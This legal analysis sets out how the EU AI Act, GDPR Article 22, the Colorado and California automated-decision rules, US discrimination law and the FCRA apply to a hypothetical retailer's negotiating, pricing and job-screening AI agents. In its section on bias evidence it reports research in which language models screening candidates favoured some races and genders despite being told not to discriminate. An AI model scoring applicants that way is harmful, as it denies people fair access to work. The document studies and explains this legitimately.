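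### The negotiating agent

Buying stock is not a listed use either. Several entries in Annex III cover only systems that evaluate natural persons, so they exclude a system intended to assess only companies. The Commission's example is an AI system that uses companies' balance sheets to judge whether they are creditworthy. Under the draft, the system is outside the credit category even if it also assesses an owner who personally backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

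Some suppliers, however, are sole traders or freelancers, who are natural persons, and the employment category includes access to self-employment. Under the draft, a platform that ranks self-employed people for customers is high-risk, and so is a company tool that ranks outside lawyers by response time and performance ratings. A system that evaluates tenders is not high-risk merely because a sole trader might submit one, but it has to evaluate the proposal and not, in effect, the person behind it.

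Most of the retailer's bargaining would therefore be outside Annex III. An agent that compares candle quotes from a company and a self-employed candle maker is evaluating offers. If the retailer also intends it to choose freelance photographers by their past reliability, it is selecting people and is probably high-risk. The candle maker may depend on the retailer for income as much as the photographer does, but only the photographer benefits from the high-risk rules.

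### What outsiders receive

The table shows the provisions that come closest to giving outsiders something they can use.

| Provision | Who must act | Who can benefit | The retailer's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI interaction, Article 50(1) | Provider | People who deal directly with the agent | Negotiating, and screening if it converses with applicants |
| Notice of high-risk use, Article 26(11) | Deployer | People the agent makes or helps make decisions about | Screening |
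| Impact assessment, Article 27 | Certain deployers | Affected people, indirectly | None |
| Complaint, Article 85 | Market surveillance authority | Any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach | All three |
| Explanation, Article 86 | Deployer | People significantly affected by a decision | Screening |

The provider of a high-risk system must also, among other things, manage risks, prepare technical documentation, assess whether the system complies and register it. This work may protect applicants better than any notice, because the provider can fix a fault before the agent rejects anyone. But applicants have no general right to see the documentation, and the Act lets providers of recruitment systems assess compliance themselves, so a retailer that builds and uses its own screening agent can also be the one that assesses it.

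**Disclosure of AI interaction.** This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever the agent's class. The Commission explained it in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (July 2026). According to the law firm William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, an agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, which discusses the earlier draft of the guidelines, adds that the duty covers third parties the agent meets while carrying out its task. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* notes an exception if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with an AI.

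The negotiating agent, which the high-risk rules mostly don't cover, therefore has to identify itself as an AI to a sales manager who answers its emails. This applies even if the supplier is a company, because the sales manager is a natural person. She learns that she is bargaining with the retailer's AI, but not the highest price it is authorised to pay or what it has offered her competitors.

The disclosure duty may not apply to the other two agents. *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists direct communication with a natural person among the conditions for the duty. An agent that only ranks applications or displays a price probably does not meet this condition. The screening agent would meet it if it interviewed applicants by chat.

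**Notice of high-risk use.** Article 26(11) partly fills this gap for applicants by requiring deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about natural persons to tell those people that they are subject to the system's use. The retailer owes this duty whether it built the screening agent or bought it. The applicant would learn that an agent had a part in the decision, but the notice does not have to include her ranking or the reasons for it.

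**Impact assessment.** Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing. Ordinary employers are not covered, so the retailer can start screening applicants without an assessment. Deployers that are covered must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but the article does not require them to send the results to the people affected.

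The strongest individual right is the right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (European Commission). A person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

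The decision does not have to be fully automated, so an applicant could use this right even if a recruiter rejected her after looking at the agent's ranking. But the right does not oblige the retailer to reconsider her application. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. How well they do this will depend on how much detail authorities and courts demand. For example, "Your experience did not match the role" may describe a main element of the decision, but it would not help an applicant prove that the agent marked her down for her age.

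Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. According to a paper published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, this overlap is likely to limit the practical effect of Article 86. The new right probably matters most where a human was involved enough in the decision that the data protection rule does not apply.

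**Complaint.** Any individual or legal entity with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains. A limited company that supplies the retailer can therefore complain if the negotiating agent hides that it is an AI. It cannot use the procedure to contest a bad price, because the Act does not regulate prices. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to compensation or a new decision.

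A national authority would normally supervise the retailer. If an AI company screens its own job applicants with an agent built on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises it instead. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

### Turning a general assistant into a screening agent

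A company can take on a provider's duties without building an AI system. Under Article 25(1)(c), it becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. Suppose the retailer buys an assistant for drafting emails and summarising documents, and the human resources department starts using it to sift CVs. According to Data Protection Report, this kind of use is enough to make the retailer a provider, and so is creating an agent for a high-risk purpose.

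Which company is the provider may depend on how the vendor described the assistant. If the vendor consistently excluded recruitment, the retailer has given the assistant a new purpose and becomes its provider. If the vendor promoted the assistant for every kind of office work and excluded nothing, the draft guidelines would probably treat it as high-risk from the start. The vendor would then be the provider, and the retailer would remain a deployer that uses the assistant as intended.

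This gives vendors a good reason to exclude recruitment clearly and leaves their customers with the risk. A few employees could make the retailer a provider by writing instructions, and its management might not find out until an applicant complained. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify how much a user must do to change a system's purpose.

### The delay to December 2027

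The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which made these changes, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons: delays in technical standards and in the national arrangements for supervision and compliance checks. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

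Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies the postponed rules as the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the notice to applicants and the duties of providers and deployers. Until December 2027, an applicant who claimed a right to an explanation under Article 86 would probably lose. She could argue that the right has applied since August 2026 because Article 86 is in a different chapter, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes the system high-risk does not apply yet.

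Some applicants may have to wait much longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. In the Commission's draft, the same transitional rule covers systems already put into service, which would include the retailer's own agent. If the retailer starts using its screening agent in November 2027 and does not change its design, an applicant rejected in 2030 may have no right to notice or an explanation under the Act.

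Agents that a company buys may stay outside the high-risk rules for even longer. Cooley explains that the transitional rule works by type and model, so a vendor can keep supplying a type it first marketed before the deadline as long as the design does not materially change. The retailer might then buy a screening agent in 2029 that is still exempt.

Few agents stay the same for years. Replacing the underlying model or letting the agent reject people it previously only ranked looks like a significant change of design. A small edit to the agent's written instructions is harder to classify, although it could change which applicants the agent rejects.

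## Which laws apply because a decision is made about a person?

EU data protection law applies when a company uses software to make an important decision about a person, and new rules in Colorado and California will do the same from 1 January 2027. All three apply whether or not anyone sold the software, so a retailer that builds its own screening agent owes a rejected applicant much the same as one that buys the agent. The applicant can already use the EU data protection law, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027.

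This trigger needs personal data and a decision about an individual. Most suppliers, and many other outsiders whom an agent can harm, have neither.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

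A rejection is **solely automated** if the retailer's screening agent rejects the lowest-ranked applicants and nobody looks at their applications. It is probably still solely automated if a recruiter clicks "approve" on every rejection. European data protection authorities have said in guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. If the recruiter reads the applications and sometimes overrules the agent, Article 22 does not apply.

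The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of "similarly significant" effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Prices are a harder case, but EU guidelines on automated decision-making accept that individual prices could count if they were so high that they effectively barred someone from buying. Charging a shopper €2 extra for a lamp falls far short of that.

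In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either firm, because the lender could say that it had not calculated the score and the agency could say that it had not refused the loan.

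The retailer both ranks its applicants and rejects them, so it cannot use this loophole. But the ruling still helps an applicant whom a recruiter formally rejected. If the recruiter nearly always follows the agent's ranking, the applicant can argue that the ranking was the real decision. The Court has not yet said how far this argument works inside a single company.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitles people in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If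 the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

A rejected applicant could learn, for example, that a two-year gap in her employment put her below the cut-off, which is much more useful than "Your experience did not match the role". But she has to know that an agent rejected her before she can ask why. The GDPR requires the company to tell her about such decisions, though a company that ignores Article 22 may ignore that duty too.

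The GDPR also covers some people to whom the AI Act gives no rights. It applies when a company processes personal data in the context of an EU establishment's activities, wherever the person lives. If the European retailer itself screens applicants in Denver, those applicants can rely on Article 22.

### Changes in the EU and Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The three situations are unchanged, but the proposal adds that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Currently, an applicant can object that the retailer did not need an agent because recruiters could have read the applications. The proposed wording would make that objection much weaker, although she could still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

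Britain went further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows significant solely automated decisions, which were generally prohibited before, as long as the company follows certain safeguards. It keeps tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A company must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, ask for a human to intervene and contest the outcome. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. A British applicant therefore keeps most of the procedural rights but, in an ordinary case, can no longer argue that the company should not have automated the decision at all.

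### Colorado's first attempt

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute. Senate Bill 24-205 regulated "high-risk" AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature later dropped parts of it, including a duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The 2024 Act never operated in practice. Its start date moved from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer, and on 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to strike down the Act. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its repeal of the old text apparently takes effect then too, so the 2024 duties may formally have begun in June, but a court order prevents the attorney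 general from enforcing them.

The 2024 Act would have protected outsiders by requiring companies to check their systems for discrimination. Its replacement mainly requires companies to inform the individual and give her a way to respond. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new rights as enhanced transparency for consumers, and they may well help an applicant whose file contains a wrong date. But if an agent marks down applicants over fifty by a few points each, no applicant can tell from her own notice. An impact assessment under the 2024 Act might have found the pattern.

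### Which decisions the new Colorado Act covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The Act's main duties apply when the output "materially influences" a "consequential decision".

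A consequential decision concerns a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven covered domains:

- education;
- employment, if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship;
- the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado;
- financial or lending services;
- insurance;
- health care;
- essential government services and public benefits.

The Act excludes advertising, search, product recommendations, fraud prevention and routine tasks such as scheduling. It protects consumers, who by its definition include job applicants who live in Colorado and anyone a company doing business there evaluates for an opportunity in the state. Someone in Dublin who applies for a job in Denver would therefore be covered.

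To meet the material influence test, the agent's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Clerical uses do not count. Unlike Article 22, this test can cover a decision that a human makes with great care, as long as the agent's output helped determine it.

Proving what influenced a recruiter is hard, so the attorney general has proposed a presumption. Under the 6 October version, an output would count as a material influence if it was about the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. The company could rebut this by showing, for instance, that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, describes this version and the US Chamber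 of Commerce's objections to it.

The Chamber objects that presuming influence from agreement confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even to a recruiter who read an application carefully and happened to agree with the agent, so the Chamber says the rule "penalizes accuracy". That is a fair criticism of the presumption alone, but a careful recruiter can rebut the presumption, and the company holds the records of what she read. An applicant who had to prove that the agent influenced the decision would have almost no evidence.

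**Prices and other terms.** The Act also covers decisions about individual prices, compensation or other material terms, but only if the terms concern a covered domain and are reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, effectively deny or otherwise fundamentally alter the person's access to it. The attorney general's first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026), gives the example of a tenant who has to pay a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because a system scored her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100.

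Even an unfairly high price for a sofa is not covered, because ordinary shopping is not a covered domain. Within the covered domains, a price counts as an "adverse outcome" only if it is worse than the terms offered to similarly situated consumers. An adverse outcome triggers the later notice and rights. The company knows what those consumers paid, but the person who paid more usually doesn't.

### Companies that build their own tools

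The Colorado Act divides duties between developers, who mainly have to document a tool for the companies that use it, and deployers, who use it on people. A company is not a developer if it develops and uses automated decision-making technology "for internal purposes" and does not let anyone else use it to make consequential decisions. The Act counts use by affiliates as internal, so the retailer could probably share its screening agent with a subsidiary. The retailer would lose this exclusion if it gave the agent to an independent franchisee to screen its own applicants.

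This exclusion appears only in the definition of a developer. A deployer is any person doing business in Colorado that deploys covered ADMT, and that definition does not exempt a company that wrote its own. The Act does not define "deploy", but the August draft defines it as making use of covered ADMT in a way that materially influences a consequential decision. The retailer that builds its own screening agent is therefore a deployer and must give applicants the same notices and review as a retailer that bought one.

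A vendor must give deployers a statement of intended and harmful uses, a description of the training data, the tool's known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. A company that builds its own agent has no such duty. The company that licensed the general-purpose model to the retailer may not have one either, because the Act excludes a component maker that has no actual knowledge that its component is used in covered ADMT. So possibly nobody has to write down what the agent is for or where it fails. The EU AI Act, by contrast, gives a company that builds its own high-risk agent a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

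The exclusion also makes it unclear what information an applicant can request. The deployer must offer a way to ask for the tool's name, version and developer and the sources of personal data, "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". A retailer without a developer could argue that it doesn't have to provide any of this because it received no information from one. The argument is weak, since the retailer already has the information and the wording seems meant for companies that depend on a vendor. The final rules could clarify this.

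### What a rejected applicant receives in Colorado

Before the agent influences a decision, the retailer must give clear notice that it uses covered automated decision-making technology. A prominent link on the job application page is enough, so applicants may scroll past it.

The more useful notice comes after an adverse outcome. Within 30 days of the decision, the retailer must give her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it, a simple way to request more information, and an explanation of her rights.

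The Act does not expressly require reasons, but the August draft rules would. Under the draft, saying that the applicant did not meet "internal standards or policies" would be insufficient, while credit score and length of employment would be specific enough. If the tool inferred something about her, such as her socioeconomic status, the retailer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. It would also have to disclose any score that was a principal reason for the outcome. These proposals have changed since August and may change again. A related proposal in the October draft would let people obtain their final rank or score on request. Crenshaw objects to it because a disclosed score could help someone work out how the model operates.

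The applicant can then do two things:

- **Correct her data.** She can have factually incorrect or materially inaccurate personal data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the agent read six years of experience as six months, she can correct the six months. She cannot demand a different score.
- **Ask for human review.** The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, training for the task and access to the main factors behind the output. She must consider the relevant evidence that is available and must not default to the agent's answer.

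The company has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act does not define. A retailer that rejected 20,000 people for seasonal jobs might say it cannot review them all. The retailer may also have filled the job by the time an applicant receives her notice, and the Act does not require it to keep the job open.

### Who can enforce the Colorado Act

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so an applicant who never receives her notice can report the retailer but cannot sue it under the Act. She keeps any claim she has under other laws, including Colorado's anti-discrimination act, and complying with the new Act is no defence to such a claim.

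If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the company gets a notice and 60 days to fix it before the attorney general takes action. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provisions expire on 1 January 2030. A cure period works well for violations such as a missing website link, but it does much less for an applicant whose notice arrives four months late.

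The legislature seems to have expected little enforcement in the first year. It appropriated $46,190 to the Department of Law for 2026–27, assuming the Act would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general has said his office will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber would prefer a binding delay, such as a grace period, staged dates or at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. If the attorney general has no power to grant one, it asks him to write the enforcement policy into the rules instead. In October, the privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules.

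The lawsuit may delay enforcement further. On 27 April 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 Act or any replacement passed in the same session (*Minute Order*, 2026). The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after final adoption of the rules to make that request, and the attorney general must adopt them by 1 January 2027. If he adopts them in late December, xAI could file in January, and the court might not rule for some time after that.

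The order does not postpone the Act itself, so in January 2027 the retailer will probably owe a rejected applicant a notice. This is an unusually clear remedy gap, because the only body that could make the retailer send the notice has agreed not to enforce the duty. Even if xAI eventually loses, the order still protects the retailer from enforcement for violations before the cut-off.

### California's model

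California's regulations on automated decision-making technology also take effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike Colorado's law, which has no size threshold, they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, because they are part of the state's consumer privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists these thresholds as annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

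In California, a tool counts as ADMT only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. It does not count if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European test. If the retailer has a trained recruiter properly review every application, Article 22 no longer applies and the California rules would not apply either, but the Colorado Act still applies if the agent's ranking affects who gets an interview.

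| | GDPR, Article 22 | Colorado, SB 26-189 | California regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | Decides alone, or with only token review | Materially influences the decision | Decides without qualified human involvement |
| Decisions covered | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Seven domains, including terms that limit access | Provision or denial of services in finance, housing, education, employment and health care |
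| Before the decision | Information about the automated decision | General public notice | Detailed notice, including the right to opt out |
| After the decision | Explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest | Notice within 30 days, correction and limited human review | Access to information about how the tool reached its output |
| Can the person avoid the tool? | Yes, unless an exception applies | No | Sometimes, unless the business offers a human appeal |

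California requires a more detailed notice than Colorado does, and requires it earlier. The notice must explain which categories of information affect the output, what part a human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. The business must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

When deciding whom to admit or hire, a business does not have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess a person's ability to perform, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant would find it hard to challenge a business's claim to this exception because she would need evidence about how the tool treats other applicants.

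### The retailer's three agents

The screening agent fits this trigger best. In the EU, when it rejects the lowest-ranked applicants, it makes solely automated decisions with significant effects, so the retailer needs one of the exceptions. The retailer might argue that a very large number of applications makes automatic shortlisting necessary, and the European guidelines allow for that possibility. In Colorado, the agent ranks people for employment and the retailer is a deployer, whether it bought the agent or built it. How an applicant might prove discrimination is a separate question, mostly for employment law.

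These laws mostly don't cover the pricing agent. An ordinary price difference is unlikely to be significant enough for Article 22, and Colorado's law does not cover retail goods. This changes if the agent also sets the terms of shoppers' instalment plans. The August draft counts these plans as a financial or lending service, so a shopper whose terms were bad enough to keep her from using the plan could be entitled to a notice and a review. She would not have these rights over the price of the sofa itself, though laws aimed specifically at prices may give her others.

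Colorado's older privacy act lets people opt out of some profiling. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that this covers decisions to provide or deny certain services, including "essential goods and services". That might include an agent's refusal to sell someone groceries, but charging her more for them is not obviously a denial.

The negotiating agent is the least likely to trigger these laws. When it offers a limited company a bad price, it makes no decision about an individual, even if it processes the sales manager's name and email address. A self-employed photographer has a stronger case in the EU, because the GDPR protects natural persons in business as well as in private life. If the agent automatically drops her as a supplier and she depends on the retailer for most of her income, she could argue that the effect is significant. In Colorado she probably has no claim under the new Act, because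 its employment domain requires at least a possible employer-employee relationship.

### Harm without a decision about a person

Laws that apply only when a decision is made about a person also fail to cover some of the harm an agent does to individuals. Suppose the retailer's agent stops advertising jobs in a poor district because few people there have applied before. Residents lose a chance of work, but they get no notice because the agent has not assessed or rejected any of them. Colorado's Act excludes advertising in any case.

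These laws can also fail to cover single actions. An agent that overloads a small website with requests has not scored or ranked the owner and may have used no personal data. Even if one of these laws applied, a right to an explanation or a corrected file would not help her.

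## What protection do job applicants have against a screening agent?

In the United States, a job applicant can sue an employer whose screening agent discriminates against her, whether the employer bought the agent or built it. Her main difficulty is proving discrimination, because she doesn't see her own score or anyone else's. A federal law on background reports might also let her see and dispute a vendor's report about her before an employer rejects her, but it probably gives her no such right if the employer built the agent itself.

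These protections are separate from Colorado's notice and review rights, which start in January 2027, and from the EU AI Act's high-risk rules for recruitment systems.

### From application to rejection

One of the most detailed public accounts of a commercial screening tool comes from a lawsuit by Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) against Eightfold AI, a Californian vendor. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* relies largely on Eightfold's own engineering blog and marketing to describe how the company scores people.

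The software first uses a language model to compare the applicant's CV with the employer's job description. The model can recognise that jobs with different titles involve similar work. The software then calculates more specific features, such as how far the applicant's skills overlap with those required, whether the job is a plausible next step in her career, and how closely she resembles people who have done it well. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, combines these features into a prediction of success. The recruiter receives a list of applicants ranked by a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps.

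Kistler and Bhaumik also allege that Eightfold collects information applicants never supplied, including social media profiles, location data and records of their online activity. Eightfold denies that it compiles dossiers from third-party sources, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

A screening agent may misread a date on a CV or draw a false conclusion from a gap in someone's employment. If it learns from records of past interviews and offers, it may also favor the kind of applicants recruiters liked rather than those who would do the job well.

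A screening agent's error can amount to a rejection if the recruiter reads only the highest-ranked applications. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the retailer and the recruiter reads the top 50. If 50 other applicants score 4.5 or more, an error that lowers an applicant's score from 4.5 to 4 ends her chances, although no human decided to reject her. However carefully the recruiter reads those 50 applications, that can't correct the error because hers is never opened.

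### Evidence on automated interviews and bias

Some employers also use agents to interview applicants, and the best evidence on this is fairly encouraging. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm hiring for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and made all the hiring decisions.

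AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. These are relative increases, so a 12% rise would take an offer rate of 10% to 11.2%. In the transcripts, the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, which may explain the increases. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI.

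This is good evidence that an agent can give applicants a fair chance to show what they can do. It is much weaker evidence for letting an agent reject people, because humans kept that decision. Some people may also have done worse with the AI, which an average would not show. And the number of vacancies would not rise by 12% if every employer switched to AI interviews. But an outright ban on automated interviews could leave some applicants worse off.

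A screening agent may be biased in scoring applicants even when told not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which candidates to interview, and varied the candidates' apparent race and gender. The models included GPT-4o and two from 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate seemed to be enough. But interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, despite that instruction, when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

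Where these differences appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of what the plaintiffs allege in the largest American lawsuit about AI hiring. Newer models may behave differently, but US law prohibits racial and sex discrimination in either direction.

For an employer that builds its own agent, the direction of the bias matters less than its cause. The bias appeared when the instructions to the same model changed, so the retailer can't rely on a fairness test that the model's developer ran without the retailer's instructions. Karvonen and Marks reliably reduced the bias by altering the model's internal calculations, but a retailer that can only send text to a commercial model can't do that.

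### Discrimination law and the employer

Federal law prohibits employers from discriminating by race, sex, disability or age, among other things. An applicant can allege intentional discrimination or **disparate impact**, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. Disparate impact suits software better because the applicant does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

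A disparate impact claim about race or sex normally has three stages. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative.

Suppose the retailer's agent passes 30% of men and 21% of women. Women pass at 0.7 times the rate of men, which is below the ratio of 0.8 that US regulators have long used as a rough warning sign. The retailer would then have to justify the ranking. It makes no difference who wrote the software, because the claim concerns the employer's own selection practice. Age claims follow somewhat different rules, and some federal courts allow employees but not job applicants to bring them on a disparate impact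 theory.

The calculation is easy for anyone who has the data, but the applicant knows only that the retailer rejected her. A government agency could investigate on her behalf, though federal help has become less likely. In June 2026 the Justice Department argued in a memorandum that the federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with the employment discrimination statute (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). Attorneys general from 14 states replied in September that the disparate impact doctrine remains valid and that they will enforce it. The memorandum doesn't change the statute, so applicants can still sue.

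### Mobley v. Workday

When an employer buys its screening tool, an applicant may also want to sue the vendor. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of whether she can. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's AI hiring tools and was rejected each time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

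Workday replied that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. The statutes regulate employers, but they also cover an employer's agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The court let the claims proceed because Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that this conclusion relied heavily on how much the software did automatically, so vendors whose tools make more of the decisions are more exposed to such claims.

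The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case is now about disparate impact. On 22 June 2026 she also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California, which was enough of a connection to the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Applicants outside California may therefore be able to sue a Californian vendor under California law.

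The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify nationwide classes. On 10 November, Workday opposed certification and asked the court to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Workday's arguments, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out, show how hard these cases are to prove:

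- The members of the age group must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.
- Each customer switches the features on and configures them itself, so Workday says a court would have to examine its role job by job.
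- The plaintiffs report the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that did not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks. It may mean the AI made no difference, but it also shows that applicants cannot tell from a rejection whether an AI was involved. More than three years into the case, the two sides still disagree about whom the software scored.

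An in-house agent would make parts of such a case easier. Nobody would dispute whether a vendor counts as an employer, and one company's applicants would all have faced one system with one set of settings, or at least far fewer than Workday's 11,500 customers use. But people would be less likely to bring the case. Mobley could suspect a pattern because more than 100 of his applications went through the same vendor's software. Someone rejected by the retailer's own agent gets only one rejection from one employer, which is too little to suggest a pattern.

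### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Kistler and Bhaumik's suit against Eightfold relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) rather than a claim of discrimination. This 1970 federal law covers background reports for employers as well as credit reports for lenders.

If the FCRA applies to a screening report, the applicant has much stronger rights than under Colorado's law, where the detailed notice comes after the rejection. The employer must tell her in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a description of her rights. The company that produced the report must show her the information it holds, identify its sources and investigate anything she disputes. For wilful violations, she can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss, and sometimes punitive damages.

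These duties depend on whether the report comes from a "consumer reporting agency". The table applies the three-part definition of that term in the U.S. Code's *Sec. 1681a* to Eightfold and the retailer's in-house agent.

| Part of the definition | Eightfold | The retailer's in-house agent |
|---|---|---|
| Works for fees or dues, or as a nonprofit cooperative | Employers pay it | Nobody pays the retailer for the ranking |
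| Regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers | The plaintiffs say yes; Eightfold says it compiles no dossiers | Yes, the retailer evaluates applicants |
| Does so to provide consumer reports to third parties | The plaintiffs say yes; Eightfold says it supplies software | No, the recruiters work for the retailer |

The retailer therefore does not meet two of the three parts. The employer's duties do not apply either, because a "consumer report" must come from a consumer reporting agency, and the retailer's ranking does not. The FCRA therefore does not require the retailer to show the ranking to the applicant. This gap in coverage exists because the retailer built the agent instead of buying it.

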